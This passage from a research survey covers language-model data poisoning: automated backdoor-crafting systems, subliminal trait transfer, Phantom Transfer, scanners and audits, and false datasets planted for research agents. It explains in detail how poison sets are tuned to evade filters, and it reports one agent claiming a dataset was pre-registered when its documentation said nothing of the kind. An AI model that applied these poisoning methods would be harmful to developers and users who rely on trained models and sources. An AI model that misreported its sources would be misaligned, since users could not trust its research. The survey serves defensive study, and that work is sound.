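The researchers also say that AutoBackdoor's backdoors are harder to remove than hand-made ones. They tested four defenses on Llama 3.1 with 200 poison samples. Fine-tuning trains the model further on 200 clean samples, and pruning deletes the less important parameters. CleanGen looks for suspicious tokens as the model writes. CROW trains the model to keep its internal calculations consistent from one layer to the next. The table shows the attack success rate after each defense.

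| Defence | Recommendation, hand-made | Recommendation, AutoBackdoor | False claim, hand-made | False claim, AutoBackdoor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94.7–98.7% | 96.3% | 98.2–100% | 98.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 70.5–78.7% | 73.5% | 74.1–79.0% | 68.8% |
| Pruning | 65.7–74.8% | 71.4% | 73.1–89.2% | 78.5% |
| CleanGen | 67.4–73.5% | 75.5% | 70.6–96.1% | 90.2% |
| CROW | 72.3–85.6% | 89.8% | 64.3–84.3% | 93.1% |

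The claim holds for CROW, where AutoBackdoor's backdoor was the hardest to remove on both tasks. With CleanGen on the recommendation task, it led the next attack by about one prompt. With pruning it ranked in the middle, and fine-tuning removed more of its false-claim backdoor than of any other attack's. More worrying, no method worked well against any of the attacks, including the crude ones.

The attack worked much less well on a third task. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model to review scientific papers and tried to make it recommend acceptance whenever a paper contained a certain sentence. The attack succeeded 8% of the time when a tenth of the training data was poisoned and 56% when half was. The researchers reached those rates only by training the model on clean reviews first. When the model learned reviewing and the backdoor together, success stayed below 23%. The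 researchers suspect that a short trigger has less influence in a text the length of a paper.

Further fine-tuning on new, clean reviews then reduced the attack's success rate from 56% to zero. On the other two tasks, the success rate was still about 70% after clean fine-tuning, possibly because those 200 clean samples came from a general dataset and rarely touched on the poisoned subjects. The clean reviews, by contrast, were all examples of the task the attacker had tampered with.

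The attack also worked on commercial models. With 100 poison samples, a fine-tuned GPT-4o mini showed the target behaviour in 98.0% of tests, and with 10 it did so in 47.1%. But the researchers uploaded the data to the provider's fine-tuning service by hand, so the "fully automated" process stopped once the dataset was made. As before, the attacker is a customer poisoning their own model.

### Feedback that stops before training

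A complete run with 100 poison samples took about 21 minutes and 0.12 GPU-hours, and cost $0.02 in language model fees. The researchers estimated the computing cost at about $0.30. Writing and revising the samples took 12 minutes, more than twice as long as the fine-tuning.

These figures are low partly because the system trains only one model. The researchers call their procedure a closed loop, but the agent revises samples only before training, when the text sounds awkward or the answer lacks the target behaviour. Fine-tuning is the last step, and the trained model's behaviour is not used to revise the samples further. AutoBackdoor therefore automates the writing and camouflage of poison, but it does no tuning in the sense used in section 1.

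Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, showed that an attacker who doesn't test the trained model can miss large differences in how well poison samples work. They kept the model, the clean data, the trigger, the target behaviour and the poison count fixed, and varied only which ordinary requests they turned into poison samples. Across three backdoors in Llama 3 8B, the attack success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. A judge that checks only whether a request sounds natural would have given the attacker little basis for choosing between the sets.

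Picking the samples that work best individually does not solve the problem, because samples affect one another during training. Muhamed and colleagues express the success rate of a set S as

R(S) = c + Σ aᵢzᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + …

Here zᵢ is 1 if sample i is in the set and 0 if it isn't, c is a constant, and aᵢ is the effect of sample i on its own. The number bᵢⱼ is the extra effect of having samples i and j together, which is negative if they duplicate each other and positive if they complement each other. A method that scores samples separately leaves out every bᵢⱼ.

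The omission matters even in very small sets. In one test, the researchers built a set one sample at a time, each time adding the sample that helped most. The success rate was 0% with two samples, 33% with three and 76% with four. The four samples that did best on their own reached 49% together, and four copies of the single best one had no effect.

Trying every combination is impossible, since there are about 10²¹ ways to choose nine samples from 900. The researchers' method, SAILS, first fine-tunes a model on each of 500 random sets and tests the resulting models. It uses the results to train a small predictor that estimates a set's success from its text. The predictor then ranks half a million new sets, and SAILS fine-tunes a model on each of ten, mostly from the top of the ranking. Those results improve the predictor for the next round.

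After 1,500 runs, SAILS found sets with an average success rate of 77% across the three backdoors. Random sets averaged 24%, and the best of 1,500 random sets reached 56%. Testing many sets and keeping the best therefore accounts for more of the improvement than the predictor does. A defender who tests a model against only one random set of poison samples may badly underestimate what a patient attacker could do.

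These tests used only 100 to 200 clean samples and two to five poison samples. Doubling the clean data while keeping the same poison cut success to zero under the training method used for the search. Under the more usual method, which processes the data in small batches, success reached up to 71% in individual runs. Poison sets chosen on Llama carried over unevenly to nine other models. For two of the backdoors, they beat the best of ten random sets on six of the nine, and for the third on only four.

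SAILS needs only the ability to fine-tune a model and test it, so it also works through a commercial interface. After 200 runs on Kimi K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters, it found a set of two poison samples that succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 46% for the best of 200 random sets. The feedback came from the target model itself, but only because the researchers were fine-tuning it themselves.

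SAILS doesn't use an agent. In most tests, its predictor selects existing samples rather than writing new ones. The researchers also compared it with a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write poison, with the success of the poisoned model as the reward. In a test on a 360-million-parameter model, the language model's poison reached 74% after about 6,500 runs, while SAILS reached 68% after about 370. Without the predictor's guidance, poison written by a language model did worse than random picks from an existing dataset given the same number of runs.

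### A language model that learns from failed attacks

In *BadEvolve*, a system from November 2026, a language model revises the poison after seeing how the target behaves. The poison changes the target's saved notes but not its parameters. In *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) attack agents that learn by writing down lessons after each batch of tasks. The agents save these lessons as "skills" and consult them later. An attacker who contributes some of the tasks may be able to get a harmful rule into the skills without having access to them.

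This falls between data poisoning and retrieval poisoning. The agent learns from the poisoned tasks, but deleting the affected skill should undo the damage.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 revised the poisoned tasks over five rounds. In each round, a surrogate agent worked through the tasks and wrote its skills, and the researchers tested whether the attack succeeded. A simpler version gave Claude the success rate, the surrogate's skills, and records of the surrogate's work. BadEvolve added a breakdown of how far each attempt got before failing. It also discarded revisions that made the attack less effective and kept a list of them so Claude would not repeat them.

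Over 12 combinations of agent software and task collection, BadEvolve succeeded in 79.6% of tests on average. The simpler version, in which a capable model revised the attack by its own judgement, averaged 27.8%. That was lower than the 37.6% for a rival attack that people designed by hand and that was never revised. In one case that Lin and colleagues examined, Claude repeatedly attributed the failure to the wording or length of its text, when the agent had never written the harmful rule into its skills.

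Claude could write plausible revisions, but people had to work out which measurements would show where an attempt had gone wrong. In one test, success fell to zero when the researchers removed either the breakdown or the list of failed revisions. A stronger model might work out more of this itself.

The attacker in these experiments can also see the agent's ordinary tasks, knows how the agent learns, and supplies the reference answers for the tasks they contribute. In the main tests, the surrogate ran on the same language model as the target. Using the same model may not matter much, because surrogates running on three other models gave an average success rate of 84.6% in a smaller set of tests.

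Neither SAILS nor BadEvolve has an agent carry out the whole process that AutoBackdoor's name suggests. SAILS gets feedback from a trained model but doesn't use an agent, while BadEvolve uses a language model to make revisions but doesn't do any training. An agent would have to combine the two approaches to write poisoned data, train a model on it and improve the data based on what the model learned.

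### The cost of repeated training

AutoBackdoor's figures allow a rough estimate of what such a combination would cost. One of its fine-tuning runs takes 5.5 minutes and 0.09 GPU-hours, so doing 1,500 runs, as SAILS did, would take 135 GPU-hours. At the price AutoBackdoor assumes, about $2.50 an hour, that is roughly $340, which is unlikely to stop anyone from tuning poison against a small surrogate in this way. On a single GPU, the runs would take almost six days, plus the time needed to test each model.

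The calculation assumes that the attacker can train models freely. With one trial a month, the rival seller in section 1 would need 125 years. Searching on a surrogate avoids the wait, but the attack then depends again on how closely the surrogate matches the target.

Pretraining is a harder case because this kind of search needs many training runs. SAILS begins with 500 random trials, whereas Souly and colleagues trained only 72 models for their entire study. An attacker might look for good samples in small runs and use them in larger ones. Muhamed and colleagues found some support for this in fine-tuning. They trained a predictor on small runs and used it to choose sets of samples for longer runs with more data. Those sets succeeded 58% to 80% of the time, compared with 20% to 34% for random sets. But both kinds of run used the same model, and neither involved pretraining.

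### The same methods in defenders' hands

The best-developed example of a language model learning to write poison from its effect on training is meant as protection. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TextCloak*, want to let people publish text that others can read but can't usefully train on. A rewriting model makes small changes to the questions in a dataset and leaves the answers alone. Reinforcement learning then favours the versions that do most harm to a model trained on them. The reward for each rewritten batch is

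D + min(S − 0.9, 0) + min(N − 0.9, 0)

D measures how much worse a surrogate does on clean questions after one training step on the rewritten batch. S measures how close the new text is in meaning to the original, and N measures how natural it is compared with the original. S and N are penalized only when they fall below 0.9, so staying closer to the original than that brings no further benefit. Simulating a single training step takes little compute, and MetaPoison used a similar shortcut with two steps in 2020. Training the rewriter still took about 1.5 to 20 hours on one graphics processor, depending on the dataset.

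Zhao and colleagues also trained a rewriter without D, so that its feedback came only from the text and not from a trained model. The effect of this change depended on the dataset. A model trained on this rewriter's version of a set of school science questions scored 74.4%, compared with 42.7% for the full method. On mathematics problems, the difference was less than one percentage point.

The main results are just as uneven. Averaged over six datasets, the rewritten text lowered a trained model's score from 69.4% to 51.7%. Half of that loss came from the science questions, where the score fell 54 points. In mathematics it fell four points. These figures also come from the same model that was used as the surrogate during training.

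On other models the loss ranged from about 1 to 47 points, and not all of it reflects what the rewriter had learned. In one test, rewriting cut a larger model's score from 55.6% to 16.5%, but just adding five random tokens to each question cut it to 12.3%. Some of the models also scored below chance on multiple-choice questions before any training, so these tests may partly measure whether a model gives its answer in the expected form.

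TextCloak in its current form would be of little use to an attacker. It causes general damage, which a developer would probably notice in ordinary testing, and Zhao and colleagues did not try to plant a chosen behaviour. In the mixing experiments, the rewritten text also made up at least a fifth of the training data.

Defenders can also use a feedback loop to look for backdoors. In *BadLLM-TG* (2026), a language model proposes triggers, observes how a suspect text classifier responds, and revises its proposals. This search is more practical than tuning poison because the suspect model is already trained and each trial requires only queries to it.

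But a defence that learns automatically can itself be attacked. Some companies protect their chatbots with a classifier that detects attempts to get around the safety rules, and regularly retrain it on machine-written variations of new attempts. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoning 1% of such a classifier's training data could make it reject up to 100% of a chosen kind of harmless request, or miss up to 96% of harmful ones. The researchers tested a public 12-billion-parameter classifier that they retrained themselves on about 6,000 samples. A company's own system might have further checks, but the result is a reason to examine machine-written training data as carefully as data from outside.

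## 2025 and 2026: Poison with no visible trace and what still detects it

Machine-written data can also change a model in ways that nobody would expect from reading it. Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another model, the teacher. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a student can pick up a trait of its teacher from text that never mentions the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning.

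### A love of owls in a list of numbers

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) recounts the best-known experiment. Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to owls and fine-tuned a student model on the rest, and the student developed a preference for owls too. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning.

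*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a politically biased model that, without any attacker involved, passes on its bias through the code it writes for another model's training data. Somebody who wanted to spread a bias could use the same route deliberately.

The early experiments suggested that the effect is strong only when teacher and student start from the same parameters. It almost vanished when a Qwen model trained on data from GPT-4o. Cloud and colleagues also proved that one small enough training step on anything the teacher writes moves a student with the same starting parameters towards the teacher. A requirement for shared starting parameters would protect a company that keeps its base model secret, but not a developer who fine-tunes a public one.

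Blank and colleagues explain both the effect and the limit with a steering vector, a fixed shift in a model's activations that changes its behaviour. An instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's activations in a fairly constant direction, which makes the teacher favour owls and slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student with the same parameters can learn to predict those numbers better by acquiring the same shift, and the preference for owls comes with it. Another model represents owls by a different direction, so training on the same numbers doesn't give it the preference.

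Their experiments support this account for two public models. Removing the shift while the teacher generated its numbers eliminated nearly all the effect. Undoing the corresponding shift in a trained student removed more than half the preference.

Later work found exceptions to the limit. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) counted the students whose preference for an animal became stronger than any control student's. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students passed this test, with a median rise of 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting parameters and had seen their training data in a different order, 19% passed, with a median rise of 0.8 points. Transfer between Pythia and OLMo, which have different designs, was also rare and usually small. Most of these models had no more than a billion parameters,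 and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after so much training that the student's general language ability suffered.

### Phantom Transfer

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, February 2026, later revised) tested whether a hidden preference could pass between model families through a dataset that looks ordinary. The dataset paired everyday requests from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 examples, with brief answers that seemed to teach a model only to be concise. Two teacher models wrote versions of the answers favouring Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and filters removed open references to each.

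The main students were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2. After training, each one answered 50 questions that asked for its favourite in some category, such as religion. Students trained on the poisoned answers often named the target, in nearly every combination of teacher, student and target, while those trained on clean answers almost never did. An exception was GPT-4.1 as a teacher of admiration for Stalin, possibly because its safety training made it worse at expressing that admiration.

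Draganov and colleagues count 11 data-level defences, although one is a control that deletes a random 10% of the samples. Two filters used word frequencies, and two used a language model as a judge. In each pair, one filter ran without knowledge of the attack, while the other had information no real defender would have, either a clean version of the same dataset or a full description of the attack and its target. A fifth defence had another model paraphrase every answer.

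None of the four filters caught more than 6% of the poison samples, and they removed clean samples at similar rates. Both kinds of filter had caught every poison sample in a conventional backdoor dataset, so they were not simply weak. The table gives the share of questions on which two of the students named the target after training on data from the Gemma teacher.

| Student and target | Random 10% removed | Fully informed judge | Paraphrasing |
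| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1, Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1, Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1, Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1, United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

Paraphrasing lowered the average of these eight scores from 58% to 36%, but most of the preferences stayed well above zero and one score went up. Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions from the last two defences as marginal, which understates the effect of paraphrasing.

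The other five defences did no better overall. Four were statistical filters, including activation clustering and spectral signatures from 2018. The fifth was a classifier trained on real poison samples for the same four targets. It reduced the score for Stalin to zero in GPT-4.1 Mini but left the other three targets' scores between 34% and 56%.

The statistical filters were tested under conditions that made them easier to evade. Every sample in the main datasets was poisoned, but these filters are designed to find an unusual minority. Draganov and colleagues also applied them to a general-purpose model's representations of the text, rather than those of a model trained on the suspect data. The results therefore don't show how well the filters would work on a partly poisoned dataset.

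In a smaller experiment, Phantom Transfer worked about as well with 2,000 poison samples in a dataset of 5,000 as with 4,000 in a dataset of 10,000, so its success depended on the poisoning rate rather than the count. Souly and colleagues had found that for backdoors with a fixed trigger, success depended on the number of poison samples. An attacker who can add only a few hundred samples to a large collection would probably achieve little with Phantom Transfer. The more plausible attacker publishes or sells a whole fine-tuning dataset.

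Success was also hard to predict. In a further test with three students and two targets, the attack's success rate ranged from 6% to 96%. With Qwen 3, it was 96% when the target was Reagan but only 12% when it was Catholicism. Gemma 4 scored 6% and 38% on the same two targets. Because of computing costs, the researchers did not repeat each combination enough times to test its statistical significance.

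It is unclear how the preference passes from one model family to another. Draganov and colleagues suspect that models learn similar associations in pretraining, so that slight patterns in wording or emphasis point different models towards the same subject. When they tried to reproduce the effect with steering vectors, scores stayed below 20% in most settings, even though the resulting text openly praised the target. The explanation for how number sequences pass on a preference for owls may therefore not apply here.

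### Too little evidence in any one sample

A pattern can be obvious across a whole dataset but almost undetectable in any single sample. Suppose a harmless word appears in 2.0% of clean answers and 2.6% of poisoned ones. A filter that deletes every answer containing the word removes only 2.6% of the poisoned answers, along with 2.0% of the clean ones. If half the answers are poisoned, an answer containing the word has a 57% chance of being poisoned, only slightly above the 50% chance for an answer picked at random.

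Across 10,000 answers, clean data should contain the word about 200 times, and chance would usually move that count by about 14 either way. Fully poisoned data would contain it about 260 times, a difference more than four times the usual chance variation. Judging the answers one by one misses this evidence, however capable the judge is.

Tang and colleagues found that number frequencies alone can transmit a preference. They replaced the numbers in a set of sequences with random draws that matched how often a biased teacher used each number, so the order of the numbers contained no information about the teacher. Training Pythia models on these sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect. In OLMo, it produced only 5% to 36%, so other patterns must matter too.

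Counting words over a whole dataset can produce false alarms. A defender who checks 5,000 common words should expect about 13 of them to deviate by more than three standard deviations by chance. Many more will deviate for innocent reasons, such as a different mix of topics. The comparison is most informative against clean answers to the same requests from the same teacher, but few defenders have these. Draganov and colleagues gave one of their filters almost the same kind of clean data, but the filter used it to pick out individual samples for deletion. When all the data come from one suspect source, rejecting the whole dataset is the sensible response to a suspicious count.

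### Comparing datasets by meaning

Word counts miss patterns that involve tone or subject. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) compare preference data, which pair a better answer with a worse one, using features inside a language model that correspond to recognisable concepts. Statistical tests identify the concepts that differ most between the better and worse answers, and a person decides which of them the model should be allowed to learn. Using this method on a public preference dataset, the researchers found that training on the data had the unwanted side effect of making a model easier to talk out of its safety rules.

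They also altered the data for 5% of the requests to teach traits such as overconfidence or formality. Four ways of suppressing the trait reduced it substantially, although deleting individual tokens worked less reliably for diffuse traits. This result is encouraging at a poisoning rate far below Phantom Transfer's, but the researchers knew which trait to suppress, and it was plainly visible in the altered answers.

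Subliminal data are harder to detect. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) compares a model's internal response to 512 subliminal samples with its response to 512 clean ones. The training gradients from the subliminal data correlated with the hidden trait, but the researchers say they probably wouldn't have identified the trait if they hadn't already known it. A method in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) also hasn't been shown to uncover an intention that nobody has guessed beforehand.

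### Tracing the damage to particular samples

If some samples change the model much more than others, a defender can look for them through their effect. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, do this for models that summarise text. The attacker in their tests changes summaries in the fine-tuning data, for example by reversing their sentiment or altering facts. The defender first trains a model on the suspect data and then estimates each sample's influence:

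influence = −gᵥᵀ H⁻¹ gₛ

Here gₛ is the gradient for the training sample, gᵥ is the gradient for a trusted document, and H describes how the loss curves as the parameters change. The result estimates how the error on the trusted document would change if the sample counted slightly more in training. Matrices like H made exact poison calculations impractical for large models, so Thota and Nilizadeh use an approximation. The approximation takes under an hour on one graphics processor for a summariser with 400 million parameters.

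The defender then checks the most influential samples for hostile sentiment, toxic language, factual errors and bias. Finally, the defender applies unlearning, which trains the model in reverse on the flagged samples to make it worse at reproducing them. Unlearning takes between a sixth and a quarter of the resources needed to retrain from scratch.

Across nine models and six datasets, 85% to 92% of the flagged samples were poison. Unlearning restored 85% of the model's original behaviour on average, and up to 96%, with almost no loss in summary quality. Thota and Nilizadeh also tried attacks adapted to the defence, including poison chosen for its moderate influence. Recovery fell slightly, to between 78% and 82%.

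These are among the best results for any defence covered here, but the method assumes that poison samples have unusually high influence. When thousands of samples each contribute a little, as in Phantom Transfer, there may be no high-influence group to find. The follow-up checks also look for specific kinds of harm, and a short, accurate answer about party preparations would pass all of them.

### Training on suspect data more carefully

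A defender who can't find the poison can still limit what the student learns from it. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) add a penalty to fine-tuning that keeps the student's predictions close to those of the original model. The penalty is strongest in the first pass through the data and then fades so that the student can still learn the intended task. The defender doesn't need to know what the hidden trait is to use this method.

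Across five models, ordinary training on number sequences raised the probability that the student would name the teacher's favourite animal by an average of 3.0 percentage points. With the penalty, the average rise was 0.2 points. On worked mathematics problems, the penalty reduced the rise from 3.3 points to 0.9, and the students' mathematics scores improved almost as much as they did without it. One model, Llama 3, lost about 7 points of that improvement. Paraphrasing was less reliable, as in the Phantom Transfer tests. Teacher and student were the same model in these experiments, so the penalty's effect on transfer between model families is unknown.

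Egan and colleagues' method, STIFLE, can identify an unknown trait as well as remove it. It fine-tunes the same base model separately on several datasets from one suspect teacher. The parameter changes differ between runs because the tasks differ, but a trait present in all of the teacher's output should produce a change that is common to every run.

Suppose, for example, that three runs move the model by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in the direction of the trait, and by 1, 5 and 9 in the direction of some useful skill. The average movement is 1 for the trait and 5 for the skill, so the skill dominates. STIFLE in effect divides each average by the variance across runs, which is about 0.007 for the trait and 10.7 for the skill. This gives about 150 for the trait and 0.5 for the skill, so the trait now stands out.

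The researchers tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model with ten tasks per animal. They estimated the direction from nine tasks and removed it from the model trained on the tenth. The animal preference disappeared, with little or no loss in task performance. Pushing the model much further along the same direction made it mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which would let a defender identify the trait.

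STIFLE suits a developer who gets a lot of varied data from one teacher, but would be of little use against a single downloaded dataset. Egan and colleagues did not test it on backdoors, which may violate its assumption that the trait shows up consistently across tasks.

### Questioning the finished model

Model audits don't depend on finding anything in the data. Draganov and colleagues tried several on the poisoned student models. The most elaborate was Petri, in which one language model questions the suspect model and another reviews the conversation. Its scores barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones. Asking the model questions, such as what its favourite thing was, worked better. A judge found something odd in 100% of these tests on a model that favoured Reagan, but also in 30% of the tests on a clean model. If a company checked 100 models this way and one was poisoned,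 it might have to investigate about 30 clean ones as well.

The audits did much worse on a backdoored version, in which the student favoured Catholicism mainly when the user raised a related political subject. An auditor who doesn't raise that subject sees mostly ordinary answers. Half of the training data for this version was clean, and the strongest data-level defences failed against it too.

Questioning may also work better in experiments than against a careful attacker. *AuditBench* (2026), which built a set of models with planted behaviours for testing audits, found that the models often revealed those behaviours when asked directly. The researchers had to train them further to prevent this.

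A question about the right topic can still miss the effect if it is too narrow. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), related traits often rose more in the student than the teacher's own trait did, so a student of an owl-loving teacher might end up preferring another bird. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that, after training, auditors could find and remove traits tied to a single word, but every audit the researchers tried on the finished model missed a broader behaviour.

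### Scanners and their error rates

Several groups published automatic backdoor scanners in 2026. In February, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) described three signs of a backdoor that a defender can look for without knowing the trigger or the planted behaviour. The scanner has a suspect model generate text freely, which may reproduce memorised poison samples, and searches any such samples for candidate triggers. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Microsoft's team claims a low false-positive rate. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models trained to write insecure code, and it may miss triggers that vary with context.

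*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's starting assumption on a backdoor that responds to an obsessive tone about a fictional series. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. The test covered one step on one model, but Phantom Transfer's backdoor also responds to a subject rather than a fixed phrase and might be hard to find for the same reason.

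Another scanner repeatedly feeds a model's output back to it as the next input. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), this method found triggers at a rate of 2.16% per round, compared with 0.83% for repeating the same prompt. It also raised two false alarms in 1,185 rounds on clean models. If rounds were independent and every model behaved like the average one, a defender would need about 32 rounds for a 50% chance of finding a trigger, with a 5% risk of a false alarm on a clean model. A 95% chance would take about 137 rounds and raise that risk to 21%.

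*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) examines how fine-tuning has changed a model's parameters. The first version of its test wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a lower learning rate than the others. After the researchers corrected for the overall size of the changes, the test flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 backdoored models. Six clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate, since a test that wrongly flags a third of clean models would pass all six about 9% of the time. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), which audits a model by watching how it responds to further training, gives no error rates and does not claim that its method is reliable.

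### Provenance and official advice

Provenance controls check where data came from, so they don't depend on recognising poison. They are central to the guidance on AI data security that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published in May 2025 with other American agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises developers to use trusted sources, keep records of where data came from, check files against cryptographic hashes and sign datasets digitally. NIST's taxonomy also recommends hashes for data downloaded from the web.

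This is good advice against attacks through expired domains, which Carlini and colleagues studied, but it protects less against Phantom Transfer. A valid signature shows who released a dataset and that nobody has altered it since, but the publisher may be the attacker or may have unknowingly used a biased teacher model.

For machine-written data, a useful record would also list the teacher model, its instructions and its own training data. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similarly strong preferences could pass them on to very different degrees, depending on how the teachers' training documents had expressed those preferences. A quick test of a teacher's preferences therefore can't replace knowing how it was trained.

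Phantom Transfer is a serious exception to NIST's assumption that poison usually differs from ordinary data, at least for filters that check samples one at a time. NIST's advice that researchers should try to break their own defences has held up better. Thota and Nilizadeh followed it and reported lower recovery rates as a result. The scanner that examines changed parameters was also tested on camouflaged backdoors, and its scores did not change. But the camouflage did not alter the layers that give the scanner its strongest signal, so an attacker who knew to target those layers might hide a backdoor better.

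## 2026: Poisoned material that working AI agents look up

An attacker can plant material for a finished agent to look up, without tampering with the model's training. Auditing the model won't detect this retrieval poisoning, because the model itself contains nothing unusual. The attacker also learns whether an attempt has worked much sooner than with training-data poisoning.

### Feedback within a day

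BBC reporter Thomas Germain showed how quickly a planted page can affect AI answers. He put a page on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself first. In his account, carried by the Namibian Sun, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI answers in Google Search repeated the ranking less than 24 hours later, though Anthropic's Claude did not. Some of the answers noted that the page might be a joke. Germain used this feedback to adjust the page by hand. He added a line denying that it was satire, and the chatbots seemed to treat it more seriously after a while, according to the Ukrainian site dev.ua.

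An attacker who plants a page to poison training data may wait months for a developer to release a model trained on it, and may never see an effect. Filters might have removed the page, or post-training might have removed what the model learned from it, and the attacker can't tell which happened from outside.

The time it takes a chatbot to repeat a planted claim can suggest how it picked up the claim. In 2024, researchers invented an eye condition called "bixonimania" and put fabricated studies of it online, with a statement that the work was made up. Within weeks, chatbots were citing the condition as real, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). They included Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and ChatGPT, according to Smithsonian Magazine. A few weeks is very little time to train and release a new model, so the chatbots probably found the studies through search, though this can't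 be confirmed from their answers alone.

Automated tuning is much easier against a retrieval system because each trial needs only a new draft and some questions, whereas SAILS had to fine-tune a model for each of its 1,500 trials. An attacker could avoid waiting for a search engine to index the page by running an agent privately and adding the draft to its search results. If the agent lists its sources, the attacker can also see whether it found the page. BadEvolve, the system that revises poisoned tasks after an agent fails, already works in a similar loop. None of the studies below automated such a loop, so their success rates are for material that no program had improved against the target.

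### False datasets for research agents

In *Distributed Denial of Science* (July 2026), Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested whether a false dataset could mislead an agent that an honest scientist had asked to do research. They used three commercial agents: Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The five research topics were hiring discrimination, immigration and fertility in Europe, police traffic stops in Philadelphia, the safety of self-driving cars, and the effect of generative AI on people's motivation.

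For each topic, the researchers took real data and made two poisoned versions, one that contradicted a finding and one that exaggerated it. Each version came with documentation that argued for the false result. One researcher made the datasets, and another wrote three research requests per topic, ranging from a single neutral sentence to a long call for critical analysis. None of the requests mentioned a dataset. The researchers ran every combination five times, for a total of 450 runs.

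The researchers kept the false data off the public internet. They put it in private repositories and changed the hosting sites' replies so that the agents saw it alongside public datasets.

The agents retrieved the poisoned dataset in 84.2% of runs. In 49.6%, its false results reached the write-up without any warning, which the researchers count as a fully successful attack. In another 9.8%, the results appeared with a caveat or some suspicion about the data. The agents flagged a problem in only 6.0% of runs, or 27 of the 450; they blamed honest error in 23 of those and recognised deliberate manipulation in four.

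Runs also count as full successes if the false figures appear among the statistics but not in the conclusion, so the share of reports with a fully poisoned conclusion may be somewhat below 49.6%. A language model did the scoring, and its scores agreed well with those of a human who checked 45 runs.

| Agent | Full success for the attack | Problem flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini CLI | 62.0% | 2.0% |
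| Claude Code | 55.3% | 4.7% |
| Codex | 31.3% | 11.3% |

Codex was the hardest to mislead. The attack fully succeeded 31 percentage points less often against it than against Gemini CLI, but Codex flagged problems only 9 points more often. Most of its advantage must therefore have come from not finding the dataset, not using it or adding caveats. Similarly, the most critical form of request reduced retrieval from 90.7% to 76.7% and poisoned conclusions from 61.3% to 26.7%, but did not reliably make the agents better at noticing the manipulation.

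Gyevnár and colleagues found cases in which an agent retrieved both the genuine and the poisoned dataset but doubted the genuine one, because the false documentation criticised its methods. One agent claimed that a poisoned dataset came from a pre-registered study, although the documentation contained no mention of pre-registration.

The high retrieval rate calls for some caution because the agents were told to begin with the researchers' own search tool, which covered four hosting sites. A new dataset from an unknown account might be harder to find on the open web. The researchers consider this unlikely to explain the result, since the tool returned many datasets and the agents had to choose among them. All five topics are also social questions on which evidence is disputed or incomplete, and an agent might have stronger reasons to doubt a false result in chemistry.

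### The provenance audit

In a second experiment of 450 runs, Gyevnár and colleagues tested two defences that any user could add to an agent's instructions. The first was a persona, a description of the agent as an honest and critical scientist. The second combined the persona with a provenance audit, in which the agent makes five checks on each dataset:

- whether credible papers cite it
- whether other people appear to use and trust it
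- whether its numbers contain obvious anomalies
- whether it agrees with other datasets on the subject
- whether somebody may have manipulated it on purpose

| | No defence | Persona | Persona and audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent used the poisoned data | 86.0% | 80.7% | 40.0% |
| False results reached the write-up, with or without caveats | 77.3% | 55.3% | 8.7% |
| Problem flagged | 8.0% | 30.7% | 77.3% |

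With the persona, the attack still fully succeeded in 16.7% of runs. With the audit, it never fully succeeded, although the agents used the poisoned data in 40% of runs. An agent could analyse the data and then recognise the manipulation, or leave the false results out of its report. In the remaining 13 runs (8.7%), some false results got through with a warning. The audit also led to advice against using a genuine dataset in three cases, a false positive rate of 2%.

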